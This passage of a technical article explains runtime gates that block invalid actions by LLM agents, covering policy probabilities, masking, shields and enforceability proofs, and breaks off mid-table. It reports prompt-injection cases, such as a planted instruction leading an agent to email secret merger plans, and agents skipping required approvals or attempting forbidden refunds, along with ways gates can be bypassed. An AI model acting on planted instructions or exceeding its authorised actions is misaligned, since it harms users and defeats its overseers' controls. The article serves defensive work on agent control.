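# Runtime safety interlocks for LLM agents: what blocking invalid actions guarantees, and why a probabilistic policy still attempts them

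## How an agent's proposal becomes an action, and where a gate sits

A runtime safety interlock for an LLM agent is ordinary software that checks each action the agent proposes before it takes effect, and can refuse the action or end the run. An LLM agent is a large language model connected to tools, such as functions that look up an order, send an email, run a command on a computer or pay out money. The model only produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, turns some of that text into actions. A gate is a check outside the model that sits between the text and the action. The interlock consists of the gate and any rule that ends the run.

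A gate acts on a proposal the model has already made, and the model may well make the same proposal again. The gate can therefore eliminate the chance that a forbidden proposal gets through without changing the chance that the model makes one.

The idea is much older than language models. Machine builders fit interlocks that cut the power to a press when someone opens its guard, however careful the operator is. Computer-security researchers of the early 1970s described a reference monitor, a component that checks every access to a file or device against a set of rules. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, has a similar component called a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) put the shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner,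 where it corrects only unsafe choices. A gate for an LLM agent usually sits after the model too, but it refuses an unsafe choice instead of correcting it.

### The loop

Suppose an online shop uses an agent for customer service. Under the shop's two rules, the agent may refund at most $500 per order, and only on orders of the authenticated (logged-in) customer. A logged-in customer writes that a $700 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The agent then works in a loop.

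1. The harness assembles the context: the shop's instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls.
2. The model generates text from that context. The text is either a message to the customer or a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, such as "refund, order 4417, $700".
3. The gate, if there is one, compares the request with the rules and allows or refuses it.
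4. The harness executes an allowed request.
5. The harness adds the result, or the refusal, to the context and goes back to the model.

Step 3 is optional. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, goes straight from the request to its execution, usually by the customer's own code. It states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps running until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call, and that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before then. The loop can therefore repeat many times before anyone looks. Each new prompt normally begins with the whole of the previous one, so whatever the gate sends back at one step becomes part of the model's input at the next.

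### Policy, specification and invalid actions

Given a context, the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and the software draws one. The resulting probability distribution over next actions is the agent's policy, written π(a | c) for action a and context c. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which presents a rule language for agents, defines the policy as a function that returns one action for each instruction and state. This definition is simpler, but it leaves out the randomness, which matters most here. An agent that offers $500 in ninety-nine conversations may offer $700 in the hundredth, even with the same instructions.

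The specification is the written set of rules for which actions are permitted in each state and after each history. (Much of the literature on agent safety also calls these rules a "policy", which causes confusion.) Alshiekh and colleagues define a specification more abstractly, as a set of allowed traces, where a trace is the step-by-step record of what a system received and did. An action is invalid if the specification forbids it in the current state or after the current history. An attempt is the model's proposal of an invalid action, whether or not the action is executed.

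If I is the set of invalid actions at a given step, the chance of an attempt at that step is the policy's total weight on that set:

p = Σ π(a | c), summed over all a in I.

The specification, the state and the history determine which actions are in I, the set of invalid actions, while the model and its context determine how likely the model is to propose them. A gate doesn't change the set or those probabilities at that step.

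The context can also differ from the true state. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on a gate for tool-using agents, describes a retail agent that reads an instruction planted in a tool's output. Without a gate, the agent bills a price difference to an attacker's gift card without asking the customer. The planted text changed the context, and so changed what the policy proposed, but in the true state no one had consented.

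Sankar and colleagues sort invalid actions into five kinds. The table shows their examples next to the refund agent's. The last column gives the number of calls their gate stopped on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, airlines and telecoms.

| Kind of invalid action | Example from the preprint | Refund agent | Stopped calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | calling an unknown tool | a refund with no order number | 551 |
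| Wrong state | cancelling a flight that has already departed | $300 on an order with $300 already refunded | 157 |
| Missing earlier step | cancelling a flight before looking up its details | a refund before the customer has logged in | 411 |
| No authority | acting on something the customer does not own | a refund on another customer's order | 572 |
| Outright prohibition | cancelling a non-refundable ticket, even with the customer's approval | $700 in one payment, whatever the customer has confirmed | 313 |

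The gate stopped a total of 1,702 calls, and a call that breaks several rules can be counted under more than one kind of violation. The counts depend on the set-up. Nearly all the malformed calls came from telecom agents trying to call tools on the customer's device, and 164 of the calls with a missing earlier step broke only rules that Sankar and colleagues had made stricter than the benchmark's. The agents were also small, five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, so the proportions may not hold for the largest systems.

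An invalid action does not always do damage, even when no gate blocks it. Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,390 episodes that had run without a gate and found 312 malformed calls, none of which had executed. At least 33 other invalid calls had executed and changed something. Of these, 17 were made without a required earlier step, 14 were made in the wrong state, and 3 were prohibited outright (one call fits two of these categories). The true number is probably higher, because the replay could not check whether the customer had consented.

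### A sentence in the prompt and a check in code

Writing "never refund more than $500" into the refund agent's instructions only adds text to the model's context. To the extent that the model follows instructions, this may lower the probability of a $700 refund, but no step of the loop compares the requested amount with the $500 limit.

Codex has both kinds of protection. Its prompt includes a message describing which folders it may write to and when it should ask the user before running a command. Separately, a sandbox restricts what commands can do on the machine. Bolin explains that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. If the agent disregards the message, the sandbox still restricts its shell commands, but a tool from another supplier may have no limits in place.

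Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example of a check written in code. A hook is a small program that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts at a fixed point in the loop. In the example, the hook receives each proposed deletion command before it runs, searches it for the option that deletes whole folders, and returns "deny" if that option is present. Claude Code then blocks the command and shows the model the reason. The check uses only the text of the command, not the rest of the conversation.

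A gate for the refund agent needs more than the text of the request, because it has to check who owns order 4417 and how much the shop has already refunded on it. Sankar and colleagues' gate takes these facts from the shop's database and its own journal of earlier events. It treats the request as untrusted data and never counts text inside a tool's output as evidence. A model-generated claim that the customer has agreed therefore cannot satisfy a rule.

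Some designs act on the model's output while it is being generated. *MENTOR* (2026) adapts shields to tool-using LLM agents in two forms. Its prompt shield returns feedback and relies on the agent to follow it, which small open-weight models may have difficulty doing. Its token shield changes the probabilities of the next tokens, the fragments of text a model emits one at a time, while the model is writing a tool's name or arguments. This changes the distribution of proposals, so it directly reduces attempts at invalid actions, whereas a gate would catch them afterwards.

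A check works as a gate only if it runs before the action and sits on the path the action takes. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, checks on the user's input run alongside the model by default, so tools may already have run when a check detects a problem. Developers can instead make the model wait for the check to finish. The toolkit also has checks that wrap individual tools and run before each call, but they cover only tools the developer has defined as functions, not OpenAI's hosted tools or several built-in ones, including the shell tool. Anthropic also runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer's code usually receives notice of a call only after it has happened.

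A gate can also break. If a hook in Claude Code crashes or times out, the action goes ahead on most events unless the developer has set an option to make the failure block it. Sankar and colleagues chose the opposite default, so their gate refuses the action whenever it lacks the data to decide. Their default is surely better for a payment limit, though it will sometimes hold up a refund that the rules permit.

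### One $700 refund, three outcomes

Suppose the model in the broken coffee machine example has proposed the $700 refund, and the payment system has no limit of its own.

Without a gate, the harness passes the request on and the shop pays $700. A confirmation enters the context, the model writes the customer a closing message, and the loop ends. The run is now finished, which is an absorbing state, meaning that a run cannot leave it. (If the customer writes again, a new run starts with the old conversation in its context.) If we are counting violations, the run had already entered a different absorbing state, "harmed", when the shop paid. The violation still counts even if the shop later recovers the payment.

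A blocking gate stops the request at step 3. It compares $700 with $500 and rejects the refund, so no money moves. A note that the refund exceeds the limit goes into the context in place of the confirmation. The run continues, and at the next step the model may propose $500, pass the case to a member of staff, or propose $700 again. The gate has prevented one violation but not the attempt, and more attempts may follow.

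A gate that halts the run also prevents any money from moving, but the harness does not call the model again. The run enters the absorbing state "halted", so it can produce no further attempts and no permitted actions. The customer does not get the $500 that the rules allow unless a person or a new run takes up the case.

Commercial toolkits make the same distinction between blocking and halting. A check on a tool in OpenAI's toolkit can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message, or throw an error that ends the run. A check can also ask a person to decide. In Wang and colleagues' example, a rule runs just before a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm or abort. The model's role stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the model "can still decide that an action is needed", but the run waits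 for a person's answer.

Halting an agent's session does not always block the pending tool call. Command Code's *Hooks Reference*, the manual for a smaller agent product, lists how each hook signal affects the tool and the session. A denial skips the tool and lets the session continue, while a stop signal lets the tool run and then halts the session. If a refund gate sent only the stop signal, the tool would pay out the $700 before the session ended.

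## Why a language model proposes actions it has been forbidden

The refund agent can have the $500 limit in its context and still propose $700. The explanation lies in the last step of text generation. The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax converts the logits into probabilities. If z_v is the logit of token v, its probability is

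q(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ exp(z_u / T), summed over all tokens u.

T is the temperature, which spreads probability more evenly across tokens when it is high and concentrates it on the most likely tokens when it is low. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token has a positive probability at every point in the text, including the tokens that begin a forbidden request.

The same holds for whole actions. A request such as "refund, order 4417, $700" is a finite string of tokens, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, each computed after the ones before it. A product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. Several strings can also amount to the same action ("700" and "700.00", for instance), so *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) defines an action's probability as the sum over all the token sequences that come to that action. The attempt probability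 p adds up the probabilities of all invalid actions, so it is above zero as long as the model has room to write at least one of them. (A computer may round a minute probability down to zero, but that depends on its size and not on what the specification forbids.)

An instruction in the prompt changes the logits. Suppose the model would give the token that leads to a $700 refund a probability of 30%, and the sentence "never refund more than $500" lowers that token's logit by 5 relative to all the others. At a temperature of 1, the probability drops to about 0.3%. The instruction is useful, but it can't reduce the probability to zero, because that would take a logit of minus infinity, which no wording produces. Training also works through the logits, so it can lower the probability but not eliminate it.

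*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026), a preprint on a gate called FORGE, therefore describes rules in a prompt as a best-effort heuristic. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) gives an example similar to the coffee machine case. The system prompt for a shop's agent allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. When a simulated customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund through PayPal, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted it.

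### Cut-offs by rank

The software that runs a model often discards unlikely tokens before it randomly selects the next one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero, so some actions do become impossible.

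However, neither method uses the specification. Suppose the refund agent has four options at some step and, for simplicity, each is a single token: refund $500 (probability 0.60), pass the case to staff (0.25), ask for a photo of the damage (0.13) and refund $700, which is forbidden (0.02). The three permitted options add up to 0.98, so a 95% cut-off removes the $700 refund. If the $700 refund instead has probability 0.25 and passing the case to staff has 0.02, the same cut-off removes a permitted action and keeps the forbidden one, whose probability rises to 0.255.

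Sankar and colleagues used both cut-offs in their τ²-bench runs, with k at 20 and the share at 95%, and their gate still blocked 1,702 calls.

### Sampling noise and likeliest choices

A model may propose a forbidden action because the software happened to sample an unlikely option. In the original example, the model gives the $700 refund a probability of only 2%, so the software occasionally selects it. The forbidden action can also be the model's most likely choice because of something in the context, such as a planted instruction, an insistent customer, or a task that the agent can finish fastest by skipping a required step.

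Lowering the temperature affects these two sources in opposite ways. At a temperature of 0.2, the probability of the 2% option in the example falls to about one in 25 million. If the $700 refund had been the 60% option instead, its probability would have risen to nearly 99%. Greedy decoding, the limit of lowering the temperature, always picks the most likely token. This removes sampling noise but doesn't prevent attempts that follow from the most likely tokens.

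Greedy decoding also changes what p means. In any one context, the model either proposes an invalid action or it doesn't, so the chance is 0 or 1. A p of 2% then means that 2% of the situations the agent meets lead to an attempt. The randomness comes from which customer writes, what the database holds and what text a tool returns, rather than from sampling. If the harness rebuilds exactly the same context, the model repeats the attempt.

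Low-temperature experiments suggest that, in some settings, a forbidden action is often the model's most likely choice. In one test, Palumbo and colleagues asked a GPT-4.1-mini agent, at a temperature of 0.2, to summarize a document and email the summary. The document contained a planted instruction to send secret merger plans to an outside address, although the agent's prompt prohibited leaking data. Without a gate, the agent sent the plans in all five trials.

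They also tested a system of GPT-4.1 agents that looks for links between drugs and health outcomes, again at a temperature of 0.2. The agents had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a government database of drug labels. With only prompt-based instructions, none of the 15 trials complied, and the agents made 40 queries without approval. Nobody was attacking the system in this test. Five and 15 trials are small samples, but results this uniform at such a low temperature are hard to explain by unlucky sampling.

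Sankar and colleagues used greedy decoding, which removes sampling noise, on DTap, a collection of simulated applications for testing agents under attack. The agent still proposed at least one call that their gate would stop in 2,596 of 3,577 attack episodes (73%) and in 1,419 of 1,862 episodes without an attack (76%). These rates are a poor guide to normal use because the gate's rules did not let agents change any records, which many of the harmless tasks required. But they show that an agent can make many invalid proposals without sampling noise if its rules and tasks conflict.

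### How often models propose invalid calls

Palumbo and colleagues ran three large commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. Each model tried each task four times, with the benchmark's rules in its prompt and the gate checking its calls. The models still attempted forbidden calls in about one trial in ten. The gate denied 93 calls in 68 of the 600 airline trials (11%) and 153 calls in 131 of the 1,368 retail trials (10%).

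The models differed considerably. The table counts the tasks on which the gate denied at least one call in the four trials.

| Model | Airline tasks with a denial (of 50) | Retail tasks with a denial (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2 | 15 |

Most of the denied calls look like careless mistakes. In 85 of them, the agent had skipped a required look-up, login or confirmation. Another 71 concerned eligibility or the reason given for a request, including 42 attempts to cancel flights that did not qualify. Another 71 contained wrong payment details or extras the customer had not requested, such as checked bags (22 calls). Faulty item lists accounted for 27, and 15 were attempts to change an order that an earlier change had locked. Some calls are counted in more than one category.

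The smallest models had the most stopped calls. Sankar and colleagues replayed the 7,720 decisions their gate made on τ²-bench and found 1,613 denials, or about one in five proposed calls. Faults in the software connecting the gate to the benchmark stopped another 72 calls, and 17 more had arguments that did not fit the tool, bringing the total to 1,702 stopped calls. The two smallest Qwen models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, accounted for 1,224 of these. Beyond 4 billion parameters, size made little difference. The 4-billion, 9-billion and 27-billion models had 153, 145 and 180 stopped calls, respectively.

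In 338 of the calls that lacked authority, the agent tried to change something without the customer's confirmation, and in 268 it acted on something the customer did not own. Some calls did both. The large models also often skipped the confirmation, so this weakness doesn't seem to be limited to small ones.

Kamath and colleagues ran ungated agents on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. Conformance with the specification averaged 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83.7% for GPT-5, and 38% for the open-weight models they tested.

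These figures depend on the gate as well as the model, because a gate counts only violations of the rules it enforces. The benchmark allows the agent at most one tool call at a time, but Palumbo and colleagues report that their gate did not enforce this rule and that the benchmark does not explicitly score it. With the gate running, the models made several calls at once in 34% of the airline turns that contained any tool call, and in 20% of the retail ones. Had the gate enforced the rule, the number of recorded attempts would have been far higher. The recorded attempts may also include some false blocks, because the gate had to infer from the conversation whether, for example, a customer had asked for extra bags.

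### From one step to a whole run

Even a small p matters if an agent takes many steps. If the chance of an attempt at each step is p, the chance of no attempt at that step is 1 − p. If the steps are independent, the chance of no attempt in n steps is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one attempt is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p = 0.02, a tenth of the rate for the small Qwen models, and n = 100, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

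| Attempt probability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

To keep the chance of at least one forbidden attempt in 100 steps below 1%, a developer needs a per-step probability p of about one in 10,000. Coding agents can make hundreds of tool calls before they answer, so p may need to be even lower.

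The formula assumes p is the same at every step and the steps are independent. Real runs break both assumptions, because each step adds to the context and the context determines the next distribution. An exact version replaces p with p_t, the chance of an attempt at step t given that there has been none so far, and multiplies the factors (1 − p_t) together. But nobody knows these values in advance, so people tend to put an average p into the simple formula. The result can be badly wrong if attempts cluster in certain runs.

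Consider 1,000 runs of 100 steps each, where p, the chance of attempting a forbidden action at a given step, averages 0.02. The expected total is 2,000 attempts. If every step carries the same risk, about 867 runs will contain at least one attempt. But if 900 runs have a p of 0 and the other 100 have a p of 0.2 at every step, the average and the expected total stay the same, yet only 100 runs contain attempts, with about 20 in each. Whenever p differs between runs, assuming equal risk overstates the share of runs affected. It also understates the number of attempts in each affected run, which matters if the gate occasionally misses a violation. However the attempts cluster, the chance that a run contains at least one is never more than the number of steps times the average p.

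The denials that Palumbo and colleagues recorded were concentrated in certain combinations of task and model. The airline tests had 150 combinations, each with four trials. If every trial had had the same 11% chance of a denial, about 57 combinations would have had at least one, but only 33 did. In retail, the same calculation predicts about 113 of 342, and the actual number was 72. Within the affected combinations, about half of the trials had a denial, whereas nearly all would have had one if the model always chose its most likely action. It looks as though certain tasks make an invalid action one of the model's most likely choices, and whether the model attempts it in a given trial depends on chance, including what the simulated customer happens to write.

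### Masking

Making p exactly zero requires changing the distribution itself. During generation, a mask sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1, which has the same effect as setting each disallowed token's logit to minus infinity.

In the refund example, the mask removes the $700 refund and divides the other three probabilities by 0.98.

| Option | Before the mask | After the mask |
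|---|---|---|
| Refund $500 | 0.60 | 0.612 |
| Pass the case to staff | 0.25 | 0.255 |
| Ask for a photo | 0.13 | 0.133 |
| Refund $700 | 0.02 | 0 |

*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) includes a mask in the softmax formula, a factor that is 1 for actions available in the current environment and 0 for all others. With such a mask, the permitted actions keep their relative probabilities, and the agent cannot propose the $700 refund at any temperature.

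Developers already use masks routinely to enforce format. *Agent Behavior Maps* points out that a deployed agent can execute only output that fits the environment's action format, so developers typically constrain the model to a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are well-formed requests. Such a grammar can rule out requests that name unknown tools, omit order numbers or contain amounts above a fixed limit.

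But p is zero only for violations of rules the mask can express. A fixed grammar doesn't contain the facts that the refund gate has to look up, such as the order's owner and earlier refunds, so a mask that covered those rules would have to query the shop's database while the model was generating the request. It would also need the token probabilities, and Kamath and colleagues note that commercial providers don't expose them for the whole vocabulary.

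### How masking distorts the remaining choices

The refund example treated each option as a single token. When an action spans several tokens, masking one token at a time can change the relative probabilities of the permitted actions, sometimes drastically.

Suppose the model begins with "refund" 80% of the time and with "escalate", which passes the case to staff, 20% of the time. After "refund" it continues with $700 in 95% of cases and $500 in 5%. The three complete actions then have these probabilities:

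- refund $700: 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76
- refund $500: 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04
- escalate: 0.20

If the $700 refund is excluded, the permitted actions have a total probability of 0.24. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 in the same proportions gives the $500 refund 0.04 / 0.24, or 17%, and escalation 83%. This is exact conditioning, which restricts the model's distribution over whole actions to the valid ones.

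A token-by-token mask gives a very different result. It leaves the 80% probability of the word "refund" unchanged, because a $500 refund is allowed. The mask blocks $700 only when the model reaches the amount, and $500 is then the only continuation left. The agent therefore refunds $500 in 80% of cases and escalates in 20%. Both methods bring p to zero, but the mask has turned an action that the model rarely proposed into its usual one. That may be harmless for a refund within the limit, but it is more worrying if the rare action is legal but unwise, such as deleting a file instead of moving it.

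The simplest way to condition exactly on validity is for the software to draw a complete action, discard it if it is invalid, and draw again. In the example, this takes about four draws on average (1 / 0.24). When valid actions are rare, it takes too many draws to be practical.

Another way is to multiply the probability of each next token by the chance that the rest will be valid. That chance is 0.05 after "refund" and 1 after "escalate". The products are 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 and 0.20 × 1 = 0.20, and dividing each by their sum, 0.24, gives the exact 17% and 83%. However, those chances are hard to know in advance.

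*Stateful CARS* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026, preprint) combines the two ideas for whole sequences of actions. Its sampler stores continuations proved to be dead ends, steers later drafts away from them, and still discards any finished sequence that fails the final check. The store is organized by state, such as "customer not yet logged in", so a dead end proved after one history also applies after every other history that leads to the same state.

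On small workflows whose outcomes they could list completely, the sampler reproduced the exact distribution almost to the limit of computer arithmetic, even where valid sequences had a total probability of only six in a hundred million. Step-by-step masking was as far as 0.97 from the exact distribution in their tests, on what appears to be a scale where 1 means no overlap at all. (The refund example comes out at 0.63 on that scale.)

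Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, the number of histories to examine grows exponentially with the length of the run. They also report that the older method they built on, which stores dead ends by history, needed about 6% fewer steps in a direct comparison. For an agent with live tools, discarding a sequence of actions is harmless only if none of them has taken effect. The shop cannot discard a payment it has already made and sample again.

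Kamath and colleagues' system, Agent-C, is more practical because it works on one call at a time. With an open-weight model, the model generates a tool name and then the arguments, and Agent-C checks the type of each argument as it appears. Once the call is complete, Agent-C checks the call and the run's history against the specification using a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C goes back to before the tool name and samples again, with a penalty on the choice that failed. With a closed model, it has to prompt again from the beginning.

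In Kamath and colleagues' tests, this raised the conformance of both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 to 100%, and both models completed slightly more tasks than before. Because of the penalties, Agent-C does not condition exactly. It is in effect a gate with automatic retries. The solver rejects an invalid call only after the model has proposed it, so p does not fall to zero as it does with a mask. If no valid call appears within a set number of tries, Agent-C puts an error message into the context, and the model continues from there.

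## What a gate guarantees when it never misses a violation

Short of a mask, nothing brings the attempt probability p to zero. A gate can still keep the number of executed violations at zero if it catches every invalid action, which means that its miss probability m is 0. Such a gate guarantees the following:

For every stream of proposals, whatever its probability, no executed prefix of the run breaks the specification.

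A prefix is the part of a run up to some step, and an executed prefix contains only the actions that took effect. A stream of proposals is any sequence of actions the model might propose, including one in which it reacts to earlier refusals. For the refund agent, the guarantee means that the shop's payment record never contains a refund that breaks the rules.

### The proof

At each step, the gate appends the proposed action to the list of actions executed so far and allows the action only if the longer list complies with the specification. The proof that the executed list always complies is by induction, which means showing that the list complies at the start and that no step can change that.

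1. Before the first step, the list is empty. An empty list complies, unless the specification forbids every possible run.
2. Suppose the list complies after t steps and the model proposes an action. If the gate allows it, the longer list complies, because that is what the gate has just checked. If the gate refuses it, the list stays the same and still complies.
3. The list therefore complies after every step.

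The attempt probability p does not appear in the proof because step 2 covers every possible proposal, likely or unlikely. The chance of an executed violation is the sum of the probabilities of all the proposal streams that lead to one. There are no such streams, so the sum is zero whatever probabilities the model assigns. The gate executes no violations even if the agent attempts one in most of its runs or, under an attacker's control, at every step. Changing the prompt, the temperature or the model changes p but not the guarantee.

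A gate that refuses everything also meets this guarantee. In the preprint *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) therefore also requires the gate to let every proposal through unchanged if all the proposals in a run comply. Ray calls the original guarantee soundness and the added requirement transparency.

### Which specifications a gate can enforce

The proof works only if the gate can detect, when an action is proposed, that it would break the specification. This is possible for safety properties, because every violation of a safety property shows up within a finite part of the run. The $500 limit is a safety property because any violation appears in the record as soon as a payment takes the total over the limit.

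Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterizes the specifications that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs. They are all safety properties because such a monitor has to reject a run based on its prefix alone, as the slide presentation *Science of Security Historical Perspective* explains.

Ray's main example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules. It must never email personal information to an unapproved recipient, never transfer more than a fixed total to any recipient in one day, and never send anything after the user has revoked its access. All three are safety properties. Simple records are enough to check the last two, but the first also requires a judgment about what counts as personal information, which may be wrong.

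The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, because only an endless run can violate it. If the agent pays and no confirmation arrives for a year, the rule is still unbroken, since a confirmation could come later. But the gate has to decide when the agent proposes the payment, and it can't take the money back afterward. It might allow a payment that is never confirmed or block one that would have been.

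An edit automaton, a more powerful kind of monitor, can enforce this rule. It can suppress an action and insert it again later, so it can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray points out that this only works if the action can wait. A gate that must immediately allow or refuse an irreversible payment can't enforce the rule this way.

Ray's Theorem 1 gives the exact boundary. Take a fixed set of facts that the gate can look up without error, and a specification that permits at least one run. A gate with a certain kind of memory (a finite set of internal states, a few stored values, and counters for items such as recipients) can meet both requirements if and only if

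- the specification is a safety property, and
- a machine with the same kind of memory can recognize which prefixes comply.

The induction above proves one direction. For the other, suppose the specification is not a safety property. Then there is a forbidden endless run whose every finite prefix is also the beginning of some permitted run. At each step, the run could still turn out to be a permitted one if the next action is allowed, so transparency requires the gate to allow it. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden run. Ray shows that random decisions don't help, and neither does letting the gate replace one action with another.

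A developer can often replace an unenforceable rule with a stricter one that a gate can enforce. For example, "No payment before the customer has confirmed it" is a safety property, and the gate only has to check its records for the confirmation.

A deadline such as "every payment is confirmed within a day" is also a safety property, since a violation is visible when the day ends. But refusing the agent's actions doesn't make a confirmation arrive. Theorem 1 doesn't cover such cases because its model gives a refusal no effect and doesn't include the time that passes.

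### When checking one step is enough

For the refund agent, doing nothing is always safe, because no rule requires it to pay anyone and an order's refund total doesn't grow by itself. Whatever the agent has done so far, the gate can refuse the next proposal without breaking a rule, so it only needs to check one step ahead.

A gate has to look more than one step ahead when something can go wrong without any action by the agent. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller fills a 100-liter water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. Each second, 1 to 2 liters flow in if the valve is open, and up to 1 liter flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. At 97 liters, opening the valve is safe for the next second, because the level can reach only 99. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, during which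 the tank may overflow.

Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game. One player chooses the controller's actions, and the other chooses anything that the environment could do. Their shield keeps the run within the states from which the first player can always avoid a violation. The standard way to find these states is to remove the others one layer at a time:

1. Start with W, the set of all states that break no rule.
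2. Remove every state in which no action is certain to keep the run inside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing more.

If the number of states is finite, this process always ends. The shield then allows an action only if every state the action could lead to is still in W. The earlier induction applies again, with "the state is in W" in place of "the list complies". Every state left in W has at least one allowed action, so the shield never blocks every action.

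Suppose an agent manages an account that holds $120, and the balance must never go negative. Once a day, the agent can buy an item for $40 or wait. After two days, the bank charges the account $50, whatever the agent does.

A gate that checks only one step ahead allows a purchase on the first day, leaving $80, and another on the second, leaving $40. Then the charge takes the balance to −$10, which the gate can no longer prevent by refusing an action.

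The algorithm works backwards from the charge. In the first pass, it removes the states in which the charge is due and the balance is below $50. In the second, it removes the states one day earlier from which both buying and waiting lead to a removed state, and so on.

| Balance | Two days before the charge | One day before | Charge due now |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | stays | stays | stays |
| $80 | stays | stays | stays |
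| $40 | removed in pass 3 | removed in pass 2 | removed in pass 1 |
| $0 | removed in pass 3 | removed in pass 2 | removed in pass 1 |

The fourth pass removes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The shield allows the first purchase because it leaves $80, which is still in the set, but blocks the second, even though it would leave a positive balance. The charge then reduces the $80 to $30. If the account had started with $40, no gate could have prevented the violation.

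Here a developer could have written "keep $50 in reserve until the charge" without the algorithm. The algorithm is more useful when the limit is harder to see. For the water tank, it finds that the valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because 6 more liters may flow in before the valve can close.

The method needs a finite model of everything the environment might do. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield disables an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. If the real environment does something outside the model, the guarantee no longer holds. Even the tank and its rules produce a game with 602 states, and a model of an office or the open internet would be far larger.

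A gate that can only refuse actions cannot keep a system safe when safety requires acting. When the water runs low, for example, the shield has to open the valve. In the account example, refusing is enough because waiting is safe in every state that remains. Before relying on a blocking gate, a developer should check that doing nothing is safe in every state the gate lets the agent reach. Halting a run requires the same check, since a halted agent does nothing from then on.

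### The conditions

The proof depends on five conditions, and a gate can fail in practice if any of them is false.

The first condition is complete mediation, which means every action with an effect must pass through the gate, because the induction covers only the actions on its list. The agent must also be unable to alter the gate or its rules. The slide presentation lists both conditions among the defining features of the 1972 reference monitor.

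Shell commands are hard to mediate because a command's text may not reveal which files and network addresses it will use. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a gate that first runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its system calls, and holds back its network requests. The gate makes the changes permanent only if the specification permits everything the command did. It also tracks which files contain sensitive data. In one example, it allows the agent to upload a report but refuses the identical command after the agent has copied a confidential inventory into the report.

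In tests on two sets of coding tasks, this gate blocked every attack whose actions it could trace and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. These figures exclude runs that acted through channels it could not trace, such as background programs and databases.

An agent's words can also cause harm without any tool call. In DTap's simulated applications, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, the gate that Sankar and colleagues built. LeanGuard allowed no call that changed anything in these attacks. The harm was in the agent's replies, such as a misreported bill or a manipulated diagnosis.

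The second condition is that the gate has an accurate record of the state and history. If the shop's database is missing an earlier refund on an order, the gate may apply its rule correctly and still allow an invalid payment. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules such as "a destructive action needs an earlier approval" on recorded runs. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in one collection, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so a rule that required one flagged every instance of the action it covered.

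A record can also be false because an attacker influenced it. Kekatos and colleagues found that, with such a record, a simple check on where a payee's details came from missed 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The check worked again once they tied the details to the look-up that produced them.

The third condition is that nothing relevant changes between the check and the execution. Suppose the refund agent proposes two $300 refunds on one order at the same moment. If the gate checks both before either is paid, it finds no earlier refunds each time and allows both, and the shop pays $600. To prevent this, LeanGuard records each allowed call as a reservation before the tool runs, and later checks count the reservation even if the outcome is still unknown. A customer's confirmation is valid for one execution of one exact action, so consent to a $200 refund can't authorize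 a $400 one. Reservations cover only calls that pass through the gate, so if a staff member refunds the order by hand at the same time, the payment system has to enforce the limit.

The fourth condition is a correct specification. Suppose the shop wants to refund at most $500 per order, but the developer writes the rule as a limit on each call. If the agent proposes two $350 refunds on the same order, the gate allows both, and the shop refunds $700. A limit on the total refunded per order would block the second refund.

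| Proposed refund | Limit per call | Cumulative limit per order |
|---|---|---|
| First $350 | allowed | 0 + 350 = 350, allowed |
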